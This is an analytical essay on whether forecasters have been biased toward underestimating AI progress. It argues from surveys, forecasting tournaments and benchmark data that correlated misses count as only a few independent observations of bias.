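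A list of only the early arrivals would have been misleading. Eight of the 32 milestones had a median date within the five and a half years. Four of these had arrived: grouping unseen objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The other four, three video-game milestones and folding laundry, were late. The researchers' probabilities imply that about 4 of the 24 milestones with later medians would arrive early, and 6 did. Someone who looked only at the ten arrivals would have seen at least six that arrived before their medians and none of the four that were late.

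Levermore also tested whether different dates would have done better, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone arrived, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times sooner. If they habitually expected AI too late, earlier dates should have improved their score, but it would have been worse. The test is crude because Levermore rounded the probabilities to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downward.

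One of the retold misses nearly disappears in Levermore's check. Levermore used the answers of researchers who were given probabilities and asked to name years. Their median forecast for AI writing a good high-school essay was seven years, not the ten usually quoted. ChatGPT came out about six and a half years after the survey, so it was almost exactly on time by that forecast. Levermore counted the essay as not yet feasible because teachers had marked ChatGPT's essays below average, but later accepted in the comments that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had passed the bar. Had Levermore checked a few weeks later, the count would have been 11 arrivals.

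A commenter on the analysis was less impressed by the researchers and suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. The forecasts in the 2022 edition of the survey looked poor within months, and at least one predicted that AI would take about five years to reach a milestone it had already reached. The worry is fair, because a single result from one period, good or bad, can't settle whether forecasters are biased.

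Prieto scored a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and the percentiles at which those outcomes fell were consistent with a flat histogram. The test could easily have missed a moderate bias, though. With 69 independent questions, it rejects flatness only when the cumulative distribution of the percentiles departs from a straight line by more than about 0.16, and a bias of b = 0.4 produces a gap of about that size. Prieto also found no evidence of bias in an earlier set of 34 settled questions from 2019 and 2020.

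Within the pool, the underestimates on benchmarks offset the overestimates on computing power and publication counts. The crowd also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, but by little enough that it could be chance. When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong. The outcome fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, whereas for a calibrated crowd it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Prieto found no common cause for the biggest misses, which included questions about computing, the economy, and text and image benchmarks.

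Dillon's other questions from 2021 show either no bias or a slight tendency to expect too much progress. Sixteen asked for a number, and progress was faster than the crowd expected on eight and slower on eight. Only two outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, where eight should have, so the crowd was overconfident but not biased toward fast or slow progress. Another 41 questions asked whether a development would happen by a set date. The typical forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions are independent, the chance of so few is about 2.5%, but Dillon expected AI developments to speed up or slow down together and so treated the result as weak evidence. The result also fits a pattern outside AI, where *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* finds that forecasters on the sites Metaculus and PredictionBook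 tend to overestimate the chance that a question will resolve positively.

The 2022 tournament allows a comparison between AI and other technologies, because the same people forecast both. Among the 38 questions with known outcomes were the following two, for which the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median forecasts for 2024:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
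|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected sixty times as much carbon capture as there was. The institute doesn't give the spreads in its summary, so I can't calculate y for these misses, but they count against the explanation that forecasters were wrong about AI because they dislike predicting big changes. That dislike should have made them underestimate hydrogen and carbon capture too, so any bias they have about AI must be more specific.

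The outcomes in Dillon's study stop in 2021, and those in Levermore's and Prieto's stop in the first half of 2023, before the advances of 2024 to 2026. The tournament's outcomes run to mid-2025 and miss the mathematics of 2026. These studies are good evidence about forecasters in those years, but they don't show whether the later misses were part of an equally balanced set. A new check of the 2016 survey would have much more data, since the median dates for 28 of the 32 milestones had passed by mid-2026. It would also include some large surprises. The surveyed researchers put the median date for AI to generate and prove top theorems fifty years away and gave it a 10% chance within ten years.

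### Are benchmarks the questions that matter?

Someone who believes in the bias can reply that the claim was about forecasters underestimating what AI systems can do. Pooling those forecasts with forecasts of the number of papers on a topic, the price of a graphics chip and the cost of hydrogen can hide a real bias about capabilities. Prieto's results support this reply. The 95% confidence interval for the benchmark questions didn't overlap with the intervals for computing or publications, and in a regression, benchmarks differed from each of the other categories (p < 0.01).

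It's a good reply, but it requires choosing a subset after seeing the results, which makes impressive findings easier to get. Suppose a crowd has no bias on any of four independent categories, and an analyst tests each at the usual 5% level. The chance that at least one category looks biased is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. An analyst who may also split benchmarks into language and images, or forecasts into short and long, has many more chances to find apparent bias. The benchmark result is stronger than this example suggests, because p-values below 0.01 are harder to find by searching and the categories naturally reflected the kinds of question in the tournament. But the p-values assume that the questions are independent, and benchmark questions from the same few years are the most likely to be correlated.

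It is better to test the pattern on forecasts that played no part in finding it. The pattern held on the 2022 tournament's AI questions, where all four results were faster than forecast. Those forecasters were mostly different people, and their questions had later outcomes. The pattern was weaker on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey, which had a fixed date, and the errors went both ways, as Epoch AI found.

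Forecasters didn't underestimate every capability, either. The 2016 researchers' forecasts for winning at StarCraft and folding laundry were too early, and these are as much capabilities as writing Python. The claim that forecasters underestimate AI holds only if we exclude games and robots as well as paper counts, which leaves mostly language models doing language, coding and mathematics. Those tasks may matter most today, but few people in 2016 would have known to single them out.

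Forecasters can avoid the problem by choosing the subset before the results are known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with systematic records of who was right. Because each question would have a deadline, evaluators could score the milestones that were missed as well as those that were reached. The organisers could also decide in advance which questions count as capabilities.

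## How many separate causes lie behind the misses?

The ten forecasts in the table run from 2014 to 2026, but AI beat them for only a few reasons. Two misses that share a cause are weaker evidence of bias than two with different causes, unless the forecasters should have seen the shared cause coming.

### What made AI faster than expected

Computing power is the broadest cause. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of figures from November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold. The cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these roughly account for the fivefold growth (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2), with spending contributing more than better chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent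 nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

From about 2020, developers also began to replace separate programs for separate tasks with general-purpose language models. One large model, trained to predict text, could answer exam questions, solve mathematics problems and write code. Improving the model tended to raise its scores on all of these tasks together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these models overtook the specialised systems that had been the best at language tasks.

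From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train language models to reason at length before answering. The effect shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without this training and by 14 points a year among models with it.

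The date and size of the speed-up are uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year around April 2024, some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The speed-up was also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It found no sign of a speed-up on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

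Another change came in 2026, in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trends to OpenAI's figures for its models' log-perplexity. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

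Pretraining and reasoning are separate causes. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz credits almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to later stages of training, because the company's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

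AlphaGo had a different history. It learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, and it searched ahead through possible moves. It needed a lot of computing power but no language model, and it could only play Go.

This table shows which causes were at work between each forecast and its outcome:

| Forecasts | Computing power | Language models | Reasoning training | 2026 pretraining gains |
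|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (2014–2016) | Yes | No | No | No |
| School essays (2016–2022) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hypermind: MATH and MMLU (2021–2022) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament: four questions (2022–2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research mathematics: two forecasts (2024–2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The causes also act on one another. Money buys computing power, and computing power allows more pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training improve the same general-purpose model, which produces the scores in language, mathematics and coding. Go shares only the purchase of computing power. Nine of the ten forecasts therefore depend on language models, and six of those nine also depend on reasoning training.

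Even the recent causes may be less separate than they look. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's speed-up came only in late 2025, and was also by a factor of about two. Reasoning training could have reached Anthropic later, in which case the two surprises for forecasters had the same cause.

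The pretraining gains have a similar explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of research and unused computing power then arrived together. On this account, the sudden improvement was mostly delayed progress. gw also guesses that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem came from this round of pretraining.

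### How closely benchmark scores move together

If one model produces all the scores, they should rise and fall together. Researchers test this by checking whether the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

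Other studies look for the first principal component, the single underlying score that accounts for the most variation among models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three such scores together for about 97%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% across 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness, which used newer benchmarks and more of them, found only about half.

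We can convert these percentages into correlations. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Krakauer's 90% on five benchmarks implies r of about 0.88, and a share of one half across a few dozen benchmarks implies r of just under 0.5. The correlation evidently depends a lot on which benchmarks and models a study includes.

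### Why these correlations are not ρ

These studies correlate scores, whereas ρ is the correlation between surprises. Scores can move together simply because newer models are better at everything, and forecasters know they will be.

Suppose developers release models at a steady rate while the scores on two benchmarks each climb from 10% to 90%. Each score also deviates from its trend by about 5 points, independently of the other. The trend contributes a variance of 80²/12, or about 533, and the deviations contribute 25, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 533/558, or about 0.96. But if forecasters had predicted both trends correctly, only the independent deviations would have surprised them, and ρ would be zero.

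Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November. The trend that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models gave about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so about half of the 12-point rise was expected. Only the other half, a surprise of about y = 1.6, bears on ρ.

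WeirdML is a real example of the two kinds of correlation differing. In Epoch AI's analysis of Claudiness, WeirdML has a weight of 0.26 in the first component, close to the highest weight of 0.30, so its scores follow general capability fairly closely. But it showed no sign of the 2024 speed-up, the part forecasters were least likely to expect.

Comparing only models from the same period removes some of the trend. When Krakauer did this on four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for the following six months and 0.43 from September 2024 onward. The drop is consistent with reasoning training having helped some skills more than others, but the last figure comes from only four models. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.43 across four models has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98.

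Correlations across models can also be lower than ρ. After general capability, the next pattern Epoch AI found was that Claude models did well at tasks such as operating a computer but less well at vision and advanced mathematics. Forecasting questions usually concern the best score by any model, so records in coding and mathematics can both beat the forecasts in the same year even if different companies set them.

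### Should forecasters have seen the causes coming?

The misses could share causes and still be the forecasters' fault. If forecasters kept underestimating the steady growth in computing power, their errors would belong under b, no matter how many questions the mistake affected.

The argument is sound, but it can't explain the largest misses. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to triple each year, but it grows fivefold. After three years, the forecaster expects 27 times the starting level, and the real figure is 125. Computing power passes 27 times the starting level soon after the second year, so a milestone that depends only on computing power and was expected at the end of the third year would arrive about one year early.

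The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by almost three decades on research mathematics. Computing power that grows fivefold a year increases 25-fold in two years. If the researchers had known that a 25-fold increase would be enough, they would have had to expect growth of only 11% a year to predict a 30-year wait (25^(1/30) = 1.11). Chips alone were improving faster than that, so the researchers' main mistake must have been about what developers could do with the computing power.

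The few forecasts of AI's inputs aren't consistently too low either. The Metaculus crowd that underestimated benchmark progress overestimated growth in computing power. Respondents to the 2025 survey did underestimate the industry's revenue, which helps pay for computing power. Epoch AI reports that their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of that gap came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly close, so if they also expected too little computing power, they must have slightly overestimated how much it would improve benchmark scores.

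Reasoning training was harder to foresee. Even with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found a Bayes factor of only 5.7 favoring a trend with a break over a straight line. That would raise someone's belief in a break from 50% to 85%. Forecasters in early 2025 had much less data from which to detect one.

Todd recalls that it was unclear at the time whether the faster trend would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one 14, so a halfway forecast is 10. That is reasonable for someone who thinks the two trends equally likely, but it will be 4 points a year too low if the faster trend lasts and 4 too high if the old one returns. Forecasts on every question that depends on the trend will then miss in the same direction.

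Two of Todd's forecasts from August 2025 missed together. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. The uncertain trend was probably a shared shock, but Todd also admits to an avoidable error. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as a rise from 2% to 4%, so he expected scores to climb more slowly than they did. The two misses therefore contain both s and b, in unknown proportions.

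Forecasters could make the proportions easier to find by separately predicting how much computing power developers will use and what score they will reach with a given amount of it. Suppose a forecaster expects computing power to grow 9-fold in two years and the score to rise 10 points for every tenfold increase, for a predicted gain of 9.5 points. Computing power then grows 25-fold and the score rises 20 points. The forecaster's rule gives 14 points for 25-fold growth, so 4.5 points of the miss come from underestimating computing power and 6 from underestimating what it would achieve.

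One such result couldn't distinguish bias from a shock, but a series of them could. If the computing-power part of the miss is positive in round after round, the forecasters habitually underestimate computing power. If the other part is consistently positive, they habitually underestimate how much developers get from that power, perhaps because they ignore steady improvements in training methods. A shock would make one part large in a single round, with no consistent direction in the other rounds.

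### A range for ρ

We can estimate ρ from a single round if we trust the forecasters' spreads. When the spreads are right, s and u together have a variance of 1, with ρ coming from s and 1 − ρ from u. Every question in the round has the same b and s, so the surprises differ only because of u. Their variance around the round's average is therefore an estimate of 1 − ρ.

The superforecasters' surprises on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament have a variance of 0.23, which gives ρ = 0.77. The domain experts' surprises give 0.75, but this adds little confirmation because both groups were forecasting the same outcomes. Four questions are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The 80% interval for the superforecasters' variance runs from 0.11 to 1.17, which allows any ρ from zero to 0.89.

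The estimate depends just as much on the spreads. If the superforecasters' spreads were half as wide as they should have been, the combined variance of s and u would be 4 in these units, and the estimate would be 1 − 0.23/4, or about 0.94.

The surprises differed more in the 2025 survey. The outcome was below the median forecast on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (80.9% against a forecast of 88%), above it on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (82% against 62%) and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld (72.6% against 60%), and close to it on FrontierMath (40.7% against 40%). On a log-odds scale, the errors are −0.55, +1.03, +0.57 and +0.03, with a variance of 0.46.

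Epoch AI's review gives the forecasters' medians but not their spreads, so any estimate of ρ depends on an assumed spread. With a spread of 1 on the log-odds scale, the 90% interval for Cybench would be 24% to 89%, and ρ is 0.54. With a spread of 0.8, the interval narrows to 30% to 86%, and ρ is 0.28.

The 2021 Hypermind round is no use for this calculation because its spreads were wrong. MATH had a surprise of 6 or more and the image test had a slower-than-forecast result, which together give a variance far above 1. The round does suggest that ρ is lower when the questions go beyond language-model tasks.

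For questions about language, mathematics and coding in the same round, a defensible range for ρ is 0.3 to 0.8, with 0.5 as a working value. For a round that also includes images, robots or board games, ρ could be close to zero. The evidence for these numbers is weak. It consists of two rounds of four questions each, one round with assumed spreads, and correlations between scores that can be higher or lower than ρ. The range is a judgement and has no stated probability of containing the true value. Estimating ρ directly would require forecasts with stated spreads from many separate rounds.

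## How many independent observations do the misses amount to?

If ρ is about 0.5, four misses in one round provide more evidence than one independent miss but less than four independent misses. The effective sample size measures this as the number of independent observations we would need to estimate an average as precisely as we can from the correlated ones.

### What each further miss adds

Suppose forecasters answer n questions in one round and state the right spreads, so that each surprise has a variance of 1, of which s contributes ρ and u contributes 1 − ρ. The average surprise is b, plus s, plus the average of the u's. Averaging n independent u's divides their variance by n, but it does nothing to s, which is the same on every question. So

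variance of the average = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

An average of m independent surprises has a variance of 1/m. Setting 1/m equal to the expression above and solving for m gives

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four misses with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent observations. As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and the variance of the mean, in units of a single miss's variance, approaches ρ, so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

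| Misses in one round | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | none | 3.33 | 2 | 1.25 |

At ρ = 0.5, going from four misses to twenty in the same round adds only 0.3 of an independent observation. A new round adds much more. Four questions split evenly between two rounds count as 2.7 observations if the rounds' shocks are independent, compared with 1.6 if all four are in one round.

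The result comes from research on how much a decision maker learns by consulting several experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds tend to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate their formula for equally correlated experts, which is the formula above. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same variance for economic forecasts. They also point out that errors are equally correlated when one shared factor affects them all by the same amount and the remaining errors are equally variable, as with s and u here.

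The count of 1.6 applies only to estimating b. Correlation helps when comparing two questions in the same round, because subtracting one surprise from the other cancels the shock. The difference between two surprises has a variance of 2 if they are independent, but only 1 if ρ = 0.5.

### Why more forecasters don't help

AI Impacts' 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, but AI reaches each milestone only once, so everyone who forecast a given milestone is compared with the same date. Part of each person's error is their own and tends to cancel in a large group. The rest is shared, and it includes both the shock s and the question-specific error u, because they all answered the same question. The formula above also applies here, with the correlation between forecasters in place of ρ. This correlation is often higher than the one between questions.

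Diebold and colleagues estimated the correlation between two economists' forecast errors from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2023. It was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. About forty economists take part in each survey. At a correlation of 0.80, forty economists count as 1.24 independent forecasters, and five count as 1.19. At 0.58, the low end for inflation, forty count as 1.7.

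Other groups of experts are similar. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine predicted how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. If their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen would count as about 1.6 independent forecasters. People with similar training who work from the same data tend to reach similar answers, and all thirteen had received the same five pieces of information.

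Polling AI models doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that Metaculus had already settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro says the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3 among members of a human crowd. At those values, a crowd of any size would count as at most about 3 to 10 independent forecasters.

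The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance. The median cancels much of the private error, but it still contains b, s and u, and a larger tournament would not have made them easier to tell apart.

Counting biased forecasters can mislead when their errors are correlated, as a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists shows. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, examined the twice-yearly survey from 1982 to 2002. In about half of the surveys, the errors on the Treasury bill rate were largely in the same direction, and this happened even more often with the bond rate and the yen. Among 33 regular participants, a simple test found bias in seven people's Treasury bill forecasts at the 5% level,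 where luck alone would produce one or two. If the 33 tests were independent, luck would produce seven or more only about once in a thousand times. But these people were all forecasting the same interest rates, so one unlucky stretch could make many of them fail the test together.

### How economists corrected their tests for bias

Economists who test forecasts usually have many forecasters but few periods. Suppose forty people forecast inflation in each of fifty quarters, and the errors of any two people in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.6. There are 2,000 errors, but each quarter's forty count as only 1.64 independent observations, so the whole set counts as 82 if the quarters are independent. An analyst who treats the errors as 2,000 independent observations will calculate a standard error that is about five times too small. An average error that is one standard error from zero,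 which is common, will then appear to be about five standard errors from zero.

Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, allowed for this correlation when they tested a panel of professional forecasters. Most earlier studies had rejected rationality, the idea that nothing forecasters knew at the time could have predicted their errors, but Keane and Runkle did not. Correlation may explain only part of the difference, because they gave three other reasons for it. They used individual forecasts instead of averages, compared them with the first published figures instead of later revisions, and studied professionals who had a financial reason to be accurate.

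Keane and Runkle's *Are Financial Analysts Forecasts Of Corporate Profits Rational?* (1998) tests stock analysts' forecasts of earnings per share, which pose a problem closer to that of the AI record. The outcomes differ because each firm has its own profits, but firms in one industry face the same conditions. A jump in fuel prices would reduce most airlines' profits, so an analyst who was too optimistic about ten airlines that year made something closer to one mistake than ten. After accounting for this correlation within industries and one other complication, Keane and Runkle again failed to reject rationality.

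A test that fails to reject zero bias may have missed a real one, especially when the effective sample is small. With four questions at ρ = 0.5, the average surprise has a standard error of 0.79, so it must be more than 1.55 from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the forecasters had a bias of b = 0.5, the test would detect it only about one time in ten. Allowing for correlation stops the test from finding bias too easily, but it doesn't make the test better at detecting bias that exists.

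Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, objected instead to Keane and Runkle's pooling of the forecasters, which means fitting one relationship between forecast and outcome to all of them. If half of a group has a bias of +0.5 and the other half −0.5, a pooled test will find an average bias of zero and miss both. Bonham and Cohen tested whether the members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters were alike enough to pool, and found that for a number of the variables forecast, the members were not. They concluded that unbiasedness can only be tested one forecaster at a time for those variables. Many of the individual forecasts were biased, according to Mitchell and Pearce's summary of the dispute.

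The objection applies to AI forecasts too. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' average surprise was 1.40 and the domain experts' was 0.75 on the same four outcomes, so a single b for "forecasters" would describe neither group well. Testing the groups separately avoids that mistake, but it doesn't add any rounds, and each group's average still includes the same shock.

### How improbable were the four tournament results?

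If the four AI questions were independent, we could multiply the superforecasters' probabilities for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad, again reading each as the chance of at least that much progress:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.000031

That is about 1 in 32,000, and it would be hard to believe that unbiased forecasters had been so unlucky.

At the other extreme, the four surprises could be completely dependent, with a single development determining all of them. Any period with enough progress to produce the Olympiad result, the least likely of the four, would then produce the other three as well, so the joint probability would be that of the Olympiad result alone, 2.3% or 1 in 43.

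For cases in between, we can use a one-factor normal model, in which s and u both follow bell curves. Let z be the shock in units of its own standard deviation. Once we fix z, the questions are independent again, so we can multiply their probabilities. We then average the product over all possible values of z, weighting each by how likely it is:

P = ∫ φ(z) × Φ((√ρ·z − c₁)/√(1 − ρ)) × … × Φ((√ρ·z − c₄)/√(1 − ρ)) dz

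Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a given value, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve below that value. The c's are 1.32, 1.46, 0.84 and 2.00, the surprises that match the four percentages.

At ρ = 0.5, the chance of all four results is about 0.43%, or 1 in 230. Nearly all of that probability comes from periods with a large positive shock. The chance is about 1 in 6 million in a period with no shock (z = 0), compared with about 1 in 23 when the shock is two standard deviations above average.

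Joint probabilities like these make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they are small even for ordinary results. If four independent outcomes all landed exactly on the forecasters' medians, the chance of results at least that good on every question would be 1 in 16, even though none of the outcomes was a surprise. A fairer measure is the probability that the average surprise would be 1.40 or more if the forecasters were unbiased, which follows from the variance formula.

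| ρ | All four results at least this good | Average surprise at least 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 48 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 26 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 68 | 1 in 16 |
| 1 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 12 |

So the initial probability of 1 in 32,000 becomes 1 in 26 at the working value of ρ. If we also leave out the Olympiad question because of censoring, the chance of an average surprise as large as that of the other three questions is about 1 in 14. The domain experts' results are even less unusual. Their joint probability is 1 in 500 if the questions are independent and about 1 in 33 at ρ = 0.5. Unbiased experts would have an average surprise as large as theirs about one time in six.

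The probabilities in this table measure how often unbiased forecasters would do this badly. Even a very small one wouldn't show that the superforecasters were biased, because we also need to know how well bias explains the same results. In this model, the average surprise contains all the information about b, and b = 1.4 fits it best. At ρ = 0.5, an average of 1.40 is about 4.8 times as probable with that bias as with none. If the questions were independent, it would be about 52 times as probable.

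Someone who initially thought there was a 5% chance of a bias that large, and otherwise expected none, should now put the chance at about 20%, which leaves a rare shock as the more likely explanation. If they had treated the questions as independent, they would have put the chance of bias at 73%.

### What the direction of the misses can show

A sign test counts only the direction of the misses and ignores their size. People often make an informal version of this argument when they say that AI beat the forecasts in games, language, mathematics and coding. If the four areas were independent and the forecasters had no bias, the chance of AI beating all four forecasts would be (1/2)^4, or 0.0625. AI falling short of all four would have suggested bias just as strongly, so the two-sided probability is p = 0.125, well above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Five areas would give 0.0625 and six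 would give 0.031, so reaching the threshold takes six independent areas with misses all in the same direction.

The areas aren't independent, however, because general-purpose language models produced most of the progress in three of them. With ρ = 0.5 across all four, the chance that all four surprises are positive is 1 in 5, by the same argument that gave 1 in 11 for ten questions, so the two-sided p is 0.4. In a single round at this ρ, even if the forecasts for 38 questions all missed in the same direction, p would still be above 0.05.

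The test also depends on how we summarise each area. Someone who judged games by the video-game milestones that came late, instead of by Go, would conclude that progress in games was slower than forecast. Progress would then have been faster than forecast in only three of the four areas, which is little evidence of bias.

### Unequal correlations

The formula gives every pair of questions the same correlation, which is unrealistic. In the *Wall Street Journal* panel, errors on the two interest rates had a correlation of 0.66, but their correlations with errors on the yen were 0.02 and −0.07.

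Diebold and colleagues prove that the variance formula still holds for unequal correlations if we replace ρ with the average covariance divided by the average variance. When the variances are equal, this ratio is the average of the pairwise correlations. For the three financial questions it is about 0.20, so they count as 2.1 observations. The two interest rates alone count as 1.2, so the unrelated third question added nearly a whole observation, far more than a third interest rate would have.

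We can do the same for the ten AI forecasts, using the five groups in the table of causes. The two forecasts about research mathematics were made almost two years apart, but the same burst of results settled both, so it is safer to keep them in one group. Ten forecasts make 45 pairs, and in eight of those pairs both forecasts are from the same group.

| Assumed correlations | Average over 45 pairs | Effective sample size |
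|---|---|---|
| 0.5 within groups, 0 between groups | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| As above, but 0.2 between groups that depend on language models | 0.21 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The estimate of 5.6 independent observations is probably too high, since nine of the ten forecasts depended on language models and some of their periods overlapped. The estimate of 1.8 is probably too low, because reasoning training and the pretraining gains of 2026 were new and couldn't have affected the forecasts from 2021. Three or four seems more believable, but it assumes a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess. None of these counts corrects for how people chose the ten forecasts, which can bias the average however many observations there are.

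Giving some questions more weight than others to get more out of the data can go badly wrong. Suppose two sources have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.99. The weights that minimise the variance are about 1.94 and −0.94, which make the pair equivalent to 13 independent copies of the better source. If the correlation is really 0.95, even the best weights make the pair equivalent to only about 3 copies. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) show in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that Clemen and Winkler's general formula gives bizarre results like this as the errors come close to being perfectly predictable from one another. They agree that in ordinary cases an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. A simple average is safer when we know the correlations as poorly as we do here.

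### Uncertainty about ρ

Choosing a high ρ reduces the weight of the misses, but not to zero. Twenty misses in one round count as 3.0 independent observations at ρ = 0.3 and 1.2 at ρ = 0.8, and no ρ up to 1 makes a round worth less than one. If forecasters kept missing in the same direction round after round, with a new shock each time, the evidence would accumulate even at ρ = 1.

Uncertainty about ρ has little effect on the answer for a small round. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, the chance of the superforecasters' average surprise, assuming they were unbiased, is about 4.1%, compared with 3.8% when ρ is known to be 0.5. The uncertainty matters more for large rounds because almost all of their remaining variance comes from ρ.

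### The size of a miss

The sign test ignores the size of each miss, so it treats the 2021 forecast for MATH, with a surprise of about 6, the same as a forecast that was barely too low. For the superforecasters' four questions at ρ = 0.5, the one-sided probability is 1 in 5 using the signs alone, but 1 in 26 using the average surprise. For the domain experts, whose misses were mostly modest, including the size adds almost no evidence, and the probability is about 1 in 6.

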